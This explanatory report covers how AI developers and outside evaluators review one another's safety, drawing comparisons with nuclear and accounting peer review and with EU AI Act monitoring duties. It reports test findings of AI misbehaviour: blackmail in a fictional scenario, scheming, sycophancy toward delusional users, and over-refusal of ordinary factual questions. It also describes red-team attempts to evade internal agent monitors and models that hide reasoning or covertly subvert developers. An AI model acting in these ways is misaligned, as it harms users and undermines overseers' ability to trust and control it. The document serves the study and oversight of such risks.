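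These are INPO's own figures, and they cannot isolate the effect of its reviews. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and owners earn more from a plant that keeps running. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no unreviewed plants for comparison. INPO's scores can't show the effect either, because INPO has raised its standards over the years while the number of plants scoring 1 or 2 has stayed roughly constant.

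There is better evidence that operators act on what reviewers tell them. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, runs its own review missions. It found that by the follow-up visit, usually 18 months later, plants had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95 per cent of the reviewers' findings. The figure does not measure how many dangers the reviewers missed.

Peer reviews can overlook serious problems. In 2002, after more than twenty years of INPO reviews, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed this partly on a weak safety culture and told every plant to study the event. It also wrote safety culture principles and added them to its evaluation criteria in 2005. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

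### Accounting firms

American accounting firms also review each other, under a programme run by their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. About every three years, a firm that audits companies' accounts has another firm check a selection of its work. The firm under review normally chooses and pays the reviewer, whereas INPO puts together its own teams.

Until 2002 the largest firms reviewed one another in this way. In 2001 Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen and approved its system of quality control, while Enron, one of Andersen's biggest clients, was collapsing in an accounting scandal. The next year Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose own staff inspect the auditors of listed companies. Peer review continues for other audits, with mixed results. The US Department of Labor (2015) examined 400 audits of employee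 benefit plans, found major deficiencies in 39 per cent of them, and criticised peer review for failing to improve audit quality.

Accounting firms were also less threatened by each other's failures than nuclear companies were. A meltdown at one plant could have closed every company's reactors, but when Andersen broke up, many of its clients went to its rivals.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

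In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company tested the other's models through their public API. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside its own models, because they would have interrupted the tests.

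| What the test examined | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped if their standing instructions encouraged it; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | 9% of runs for o3, 1% for o4-mini |
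| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Factual questions without web search | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors |
| Scheming in 13 staged tasks, 100 runs each | OpenAI | Lowest overall rates for o3 and Sonnet 4; almost no difference between the companies |

For most of its results, Anthropic had a Claude model play the user and invent the situation. A second copy of Claude scored the conversations, which numbered about 1,250, usually without being told which model it was judging. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 advised a 68-year-old widow who was worried about volatile markets. It had been told to favour high fees, and proposed putting 55 per cent of her savings into shares, including funds that borrow to magnify gains and losses.

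Anthropic also found sycophancy in all the models it studied from both companies, though its wider concern did not extend to o3. In the worst cases, a model would at first urge a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then begin to encourage the delusions after the user had ignored this advice for a few turns.

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported some favorable results for the other's models. Bowman and colleagues judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following their standing instructions when a user tried to override them.

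The numbers are much less reliable for ranking the models. Anthropic's test software presented tools in a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with it in about 6 per cent of all conversations. OpenAI had built nearly all of its scheming tasks to catch its own smaller reasoning models, so the tasks might miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. OpenAI's automated grader also misjudged Claude more often than the other models. For example, when a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, and the grader counted that as a failure because it was not a blunt refusal. After reading many such cases, OpenAI concluded that grading errors caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on that test.

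Even one company's tests could produce conflicting results. In Anthropic's main set of tests, o3 resisted misuse better than most of the models. When a different Claude model investigated each system 50 times without a list of scenarios to try, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

Both companies warned that the scenarios were deliberately extreme and do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The exercise tested released models, not applications such as ChatGPT, and neither company examined the other's monitoring practice, such as how it sorts its alarms. The results were also soon out of date, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published them.

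The two companies do not appear to have published a second round. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use might reach more developers. In a later study that was not a mutual review, researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflict.

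### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have repeated their joint work more than companies have. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in November 2024, had run three joint exercises by July 2025. These were independent reviews rather than peer reviews, but they let the institutes check each other's methods.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. In the second, the participants shared more than 6,000 translated prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Both a model and people graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the agreement between the model's grades and the human ones. A poor result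 in one language could therefore come from weak safeguards, an awkward translation or an unreliable grader, and the institutes needed speakers of that language to tell which.

The third exercise covered AI agents, with tasks on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The institutes focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models. Two testers can get different results from the same agent on the same task if, for example, one allows it more steps or attempts.

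### Could competitors review each other's monitoring?

A review of monitoring would resemble the nuclear visits more than the 2025 exercise. The visiting engineers could plant a conversation in which the retailer's assistant reveals a stranger's address, then follow it from the log through the screen to the person who should act on the alarm. They could also reread a sample of the alarms staff dismissed.

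An engineer who has spent a year adjusting one shop's screen will have a good idea of what another shop's screen misses, and will take back any methods that work better. The nuclear industry relies on this kind of exchange and lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. OpenAI likewise found it useful that Anthropic had tested for unusual behaviour, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI had not prioritised. But skilled reviewers can still struggle with another company's system, as Anthropic did with tool formats.

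Peers may also share blind spots. Four leading developers used test environments from Irregular, and reviewers from any of them might have trusted its assurances about internet access as readily as the host did. WANO mixes nationalities in its teams partly to get independent views. A review team for AI monitoring could include a bank's fraud investigator or a hospital safety specialist, who would be less likely to take the industry's habits for granted.

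A more serious worry is that companies will go easy on each other. If two companies review one another every year, both benefit from mild reports. Accounting firms faced this temptation, and letting the firm under review choose its reviewer made it worse. A central body could pick the review team and make sure that no firm reviews its own recent reviewer. Planted faults would also help, because reviewers would find it hard to rate a company as excellent if it detected only 8 of 20. Somebody outside both companies should choose the faults, because the reviewers could plant easy ones.

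Rivals might instead be too harsh, since a damaging report could win them customers. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over an alleged breach of its terms, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The two companies still published the safety results, so some cooperation can survive a commercial dispute.

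Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for monitoring than for that exercise, which used models already on sale. Reviewers would see customers' conversations, alarm thresholds and perhaps unreleased products. The host could keep all the records on its premises and bar reviewers from working on competing products for some months. INPO's members promise not to use its information for commercial advantage. An embedded evaluator would pose less of a problem because they have no rival product to improve.

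INPO argues, plausibly, that plant staff speak frankly only because the reports stay private, but this secrecy leaves the public unable to judge either the plants or the reviewers. It can also exclude the organisations with the most to learn. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) notes that companies new to nuclear power may not yet be members and so cannot read its database of review results. In AI, where the weakest participant can sometimes determine the risk for everyone, a scheme could keep individual reports private but publish the lessons and each company's detection rate.

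Frank reports create a legal risk as well. INPO's members try to keep its documents out of lawsuits. An AI company facing claims over a harmful chatbot may not want a rival's engineers to write down that its alarms went unread for a week. A law could keep such reports out of court, but injured customers would then lose evidence they might not be able to get any other way.

Competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices or dividing up customers, and it can also apply when they exchange commercially sensitive plans. Engineers who compare ways to detect a leaked address are unlikely to cause legal problems if they don't discuss prices or launch dates. An agreement not to release products until competitors approve them would be much riskier, because each company could then delay the others' releases. Reviewers could report what they find and leave the release decision to the company or, where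 the law provides for one, a regulator.

These safeguards would still not give an AI scheme INPO's power over a member that refuses to improve. A nuclear operator that INPO suspends may lose its insurance, and the NRC can close its plant. An AI company that left a voluntary review scheme could generally keep selling its product. Insurers or large customers could change this by requiring membership, much as the nuclear industry's insurer reads INPO's reports.

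Money would be an obstacle mainly for small deployers. INPO's 2007 budget was $81.6 million for 27 members, or about $3 million each, which a large AI developer could easily afford. Furniture shops would need a much cheaper arrangement. A dozen of them could each lend an engineer for a few days a year, but the three-person business would have nobody to lend and would have to pay for its visit another way.

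## Independent reviewers inside AI companies

AI companies have shown a few outside research groups things they would hide from a rival. METR, the non-profit that helped examine the Hugging Face intrusion, began by testing models from outside the companies. By October 2026, six of its staff had company computers and office space at Anthropic.

### From the model to the company's argument

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 as ARC Evals, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. At first, it got access to models, gave them difficult tasks and looked for dangerous abilities. METR lists 15 reports of this kind between March 2023 and September 2026. It wrote 12 in partnership with developers and the other three, all on Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, without any company's involvement. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test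 early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these tests covered subjects including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

The results of a pre-deployment test depend on which version of the model the tester gets. ARC Evals warned in 2023 that nobody could reliably judge GPT-4's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing their own fine-tuning. Even with the final version, a tester learns little about what the model did during training, how the company's staff use it before launch, or whether anyone reads the alarms. In January 2025, METR argued that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage the risk because models can be dangerous before their public release.

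Anthropic then began writing risk reports explaining why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR began checking the reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, plus other material. A reviewer with both versions can tell whether the argument depends heavily on the redacted passages.

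METR reviewed evidence that Anthropic had selected. It had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it did not think its methods would work against a developer that tried to game the review. By 5 November 2026, METR had published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Two versions of one review

One of these reviews shows how an outsider can affect what a company publishes. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) examined the section containing this argument, using additional non-public material, and published two reviews of it on 8 May.

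METR's original review covers the text that Anthropic first sent. Its updated review covers the changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The new public text was expected to match those changes in content, though not necessarily in wording, and METR promised a further review if Anthropic made other changes that materially affected METR's opinions. An appendix in each document explains the review process and how the two reviews differ.

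METR recommends that readers see the original review. If it had published only the updated one, readers would have seen the report and a verdict on it, but not how the report had changed after METR's comments. The order of events suggests that those comments prompted at least some of the revision. A revised argument does not by itself make a model safer, because a company can correct an overconfident paragraph without changing how it trains or monitors its models.

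### METR's exercise with four developers

In February and March 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer). Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

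METR combined this with published documents and its own tests of both the shared models and public ones. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report setting out six key facts behind its assessment.

The exercise examined companies rather than particular models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, not just at product launches. This matters because a company's most dangerous model may be one that customers never use. Most of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face intrusion came from such a model. METR's website lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

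Because the companies approved the disclosures, the public could see less of the evidence than METR did. Readers can check METR's reasoning using the published facts but must trust METR about the rest, and they cannot tell whether a company withheld something that would have changed their conclusions.

METR's staff also began to test companies' defences from inside. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Developers can use such tests to find out what their defences miss, as the furniture retailer could by planting faults.

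### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes that evaluators with access like an employee's will check whether it keeps its safety commitments and look for problems it has overlooked. These evaluators can observe a model's training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares this to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. An important difference is that a bank cannot send its examiners away.

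Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire studies how models work internally, a field called interpretability.

The table lists the terms side by side. They come from the parties' own statements, some as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash means these sources don't mention the term.

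| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Interpretability researchers | — | People OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | — | Four months | — | — | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring and debugging of training runs; alignment | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring is planned | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception |
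| Access | Tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; conversations with staff | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Internal models and systems | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | — | Other training runs, in the first phase | Anything further that OpenAI declines to provide |
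| Payment | None | — | — | None | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publishing adverse findings | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; remarks by staff need confirmation | Goodfire will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | — | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

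Apollo's task shows how a company's internal records can add to model testing. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. For example, if a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence that it had never attempted subversion. Someone with access only to the finished model could test the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth, but could not check the first or third.

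METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, but METR sets its own priorities within that run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Transluce has a narrower job and will review the quality of evaluations OpenAI already runs.

### Who can hold back a finding

Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to one of Reuters' sources. Reports of a veto therefore need checking against the terms the parties eventually announced.

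Anthropic is building three tiers of access for independent evaluators. In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has it.

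*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that the company will not be able to silence its evaluators. That is true of METR's six but would not be true of SecureBio. Even METR must accept redactions in the agreed categories, but it can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

OpenAI's terms let the company request broader redactions. Transluce reports in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it keeps editorial control but that OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The second category covers a lot, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

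The restriction on internal-only models is more serious. Transluce will study at least one such model but cannot publish any results about it. If it found that an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion regularly deceived its testers, the public would not learn this from its report. Transluce does give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise disagreements there directly. The committee can act on the findings, but outsiders would have to rely on the committee's own account of whether it had.

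Apollo's terms limit what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. Otherwise, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents a misunderstanding in a casual conversation from becoming a published finding, but it may also keep a true and damaging remark out of the report if Apollo can't access the only proof.

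### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 18 September that its first embedded evaluator would be the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, try to provoke failures and test safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

Accenture and Anthropic were already partners. They run a joint business group that they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also cites an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. A critical report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

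Anthropic's own criteria make the arrangement harder to defend. In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may not depend on Anthropic in the sense Anthropic means, since it is a very large firm with many other clients. But accounting firms were also large, and after Enron one of the main complaints against them was that they did consulting work for the companies they audited.

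Anthropic cites Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which is an advantage. METR's staff are experts in what advanced models can do, but Accenture's consultants are more likely to have seen everyday failures, such as an assistant quoting an outdated returns policy. Anthropic could use that knowledge by hiring Accenture as a contractor rather than an independent reviewer, and leave the public assessment to someone else. Reuters reports that the partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture is not yet in a position where its conflict of interest would matter most.

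### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had broken company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

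The two explanations could both be true. An employee could break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something. Whether that was a leak or a useful warning would depend on what the information was and whether the evaluator had a right to it. Neither side has published enough to settle that.

Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Anthropic's terms address this by letting staff share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories. At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only to people the company has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who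 had watched colleagues lose their jobs would probably not approach them.

In its proposal of 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. It also asked for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### Who pays, and who does the work

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, several developers would pay into a common fund and someone else could choose the evaluator, so no company could punish a harsh report by ending the contract. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system for this exists yet.

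METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot. However, METR accepts access and free model use from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Evaluators can do little without access from developers, so the companies have some influence even when they pay nothing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power as lopsided because no common set of rules protects the evaluators.

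Goodfire's position is the least clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like contract work. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, which supports his view. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to independent review.

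A shortage of qualified people limits independent review more than a shortage of money does. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, and although it has since raised much more money, six people now work at Anthropic alone. In the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher had two days on site at first and six in total. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

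Evaluators also become targets once they hold companies' secrets. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer that refuses to share its model architecture can cite cases like this, but the same argument could justify withholding almost anything. The parties can test the evaluator's security, just as they test the developer's.

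### OpenAI's September pledge

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but several researchers think the November terms fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees often mention a problem to each other long before anyone writes it in a report, so the assessors lose useful evidence by not seeing these messages.

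Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of its scope. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the announced terms support part of the criticism. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, and it acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. OpenAI does not decide what the assessors conclude, and it cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

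OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement leading AI companies signed in September. The accord calls for an independent outside evaluator, which is a weaker commitment than giving evaluators employee-like access.

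Transluce, one of the assessors, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI has therefore not yet done what Altman promised, at least for Transluce. Mowshowitz concludes the same about the whole programme, but welcomes the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to start it voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not finalised the details.

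Few results had appeared by late November. Apollo had four months of work to do, and Transluce had not started. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on 20 October and the other, again on automated research, on 5 November. NPR reports that METR's findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI without people. Some have called for new regulation in response. The publication of a finding so uncomfortable for a developer is better evidence of METR's freedom than any clause in the agreement.

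### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which can help readers distinguish a six-week pilot from a standing team inside the company. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. Higher levels require more access to internal information and less reliance on what the company says about itself. At level 4, verification is continuous and is supposed to remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

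METR's first review of Anthropic depended on good faith, so it could not reach the top of the scale, however careful the reviewers were. Transluce's pilot is short, and OpenAI chooses which evaluations Transluce sees. METR's position at Anthropic goes further because its staff can compare what the company writes with what they see and hear in the building. But a company determined to mislead them could still keep the relevant people and files from them. Auditors could rule that out only with access the company did not control, such as complete records that nobody could alter.

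A single level can also hide important differences. One evaluator might see every training record but be allowed to publish little, while another sees only a few transcripts but can publish everything. The principles behind Apollo's terms address restrictions on publication. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Readers then know which parts of the report rest on the missing evidence, but not what it was.

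Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare arrangements without relying on each company's use of words such as "embedded" and "deep access".

### Most deployers and applications

None of these evaluators will look at the furniture retailer's assistant. METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data, which is reasonable because the retailer's customers never agreed to let a research group read their complaints. But if the assistant makes a false promise because of an outdated returns policy, METR will not see it.

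OpenAI's first assessments likewise focus on models during training and internal use, but they may still help the retailer indirectly. If Apollo found that a model sometimes hid its mistakes, OpenAI could correct this before any shop used the model. Goodfire's work might let OpenAI do the same for odd behaviour that begins in training. The assessments don't help with problems caused by the retailer's own instructions, search function or refund tool.

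Applications are also harder to test than models. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variation to the result. An embedded evaluator who understands a model well may therefore be a poor judge of an application built on it.

Most developers have no such reviewers either. Sending six people to every deployer is not feasible, and most shops would not need them. The retailer could get much of the benefit from one tester who spends a few days with its logs, its documents and the staff who answer complaints. The tester should report to someone other than the manager who bought the assistant, and the retailer should agree beforehand that she may tell its suppliers what she finds.

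## Laws and proposals for monitoring and review

The new AI laws concentrate on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and on the developers of the most capable models. Most of them do not cover an assistant that answers questions about sofas and refunds, so the furniture retailer would be hiring that tester by choice. Older laws on personal data and consumer rights apply to the retailer whatever software it uses.

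If the assistant gives a customer a stranger's address, that is a personal data breach under the EU's data protection law (GDPR). The retailer must report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the retailer must also tell the stranger without undue delay. In the earlier example, an employee read the complaint on 9 March, so the retailer would have until 12 March to report the leak. The authority might also ask why the complaint went unread for four days.

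The three-person business has the same deadline. If its assistant promises a refund that the business doesn't offer, contract and consumer law determine who pays, as in the case of the airline whose chatbot made a mistake. These laws give a small deployer a reason to monitor its assistant but little help with monitoring it.

### The EU AI Act's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. A provider must write a monitoring plan, collect data on how the system performs, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as lifts.

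A company can be a provider in this sense without having trained a model. If the retailer built its own tool for ranking job applicants on a model it had bought from another company, it would probably be both the tool's provider and its deployer, and would have to monitor it. If it bought a finished product, the supplier would be the provider, but the retailer would still have to watch how the product worked and report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities.

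In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The current dates are:

| Duty | Who must act | Applies from | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting general-purpose models, and reporting serious incidents if a model poses systemic risk | Model developers | 2 August 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 |
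| Preventing sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | Providers of any AI system for which such output is intended or easily foreseeable | 2 December 2026 | National authorities or the AI Office |
| Monitoring and incident reporting for uses such as recruitment | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, 2 December 2027 | National authorities or the AI Office |
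| The same for AI safety components in products such as lifts | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, 2 August 2028 | Mainly national authorities |

The EU's articles on monitoring and incident reporting formally applied on schedule, from 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the article that defines those systems. In practice, the two duties therefore seem to have nothing to apply to until December 2027.

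Even after that date, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without a monitoring plan. The amendments do not specify whether a supplier's new model version counts as a significant change, which could determine whether the rules apply to an existing generative application. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

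The EU also dropped its proposal for a compulsory monitoring-plan template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Large providers may welcome the freedom to design their own plans. Providers without specialists would have benefited more from an earlier template.

### Serious incidents

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood of this. The latest permitted times run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

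- **Two days** for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for other serious incidents, such as grave damage to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

A recruitment tool that unlawfully rejected women would probably fall into the last group. A made-up refund term would not qualify, even if a high-risk system produced it.

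A provider may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report and inform the Commission immediately.

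The Commission was due to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025 but published a draft almost two months late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025) explains that the draft defines a serious incident in more detail and covers overlaps with other EU reporting duties. For example, a small provider whose recruitment tool leaked applicants' files might have to report the leak to a data protection authority within 72 hours and to an AI authority within 15 days.

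### Misuse of image tools

The ban on sexual images of real people, which follows cases like Grok's, also covers systems that are not high-risk. Suppose the retailer offers a room planner that lets customers add furniture to an uploaded photograph. If the planner would also undress people in the photograph on request, the retailer could be breaking the law as its provider. The ban applies if the planner produces such images reliably and without much technical effort, and the retailer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

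Those safeguards must correct misuse that the provider observes or people report. A provider will struggle to meet this condition without reading complaints, so the law comes close to requiring live monitoring for image tools. The European Union suggests output filters, abuse detection and a way for people to report images, but it doesn't require a specific set of measures or give a deadline for fixes.

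A deployer that didn't build the tool breaks the ban only if it uses the tool to make such images. The three-person business could therefore use someone else's room planner for ordinary pictures of sofas without testing its safeguards. If the business built the planner itself, it would have the provider's duty and might have nobody who could carry it out.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

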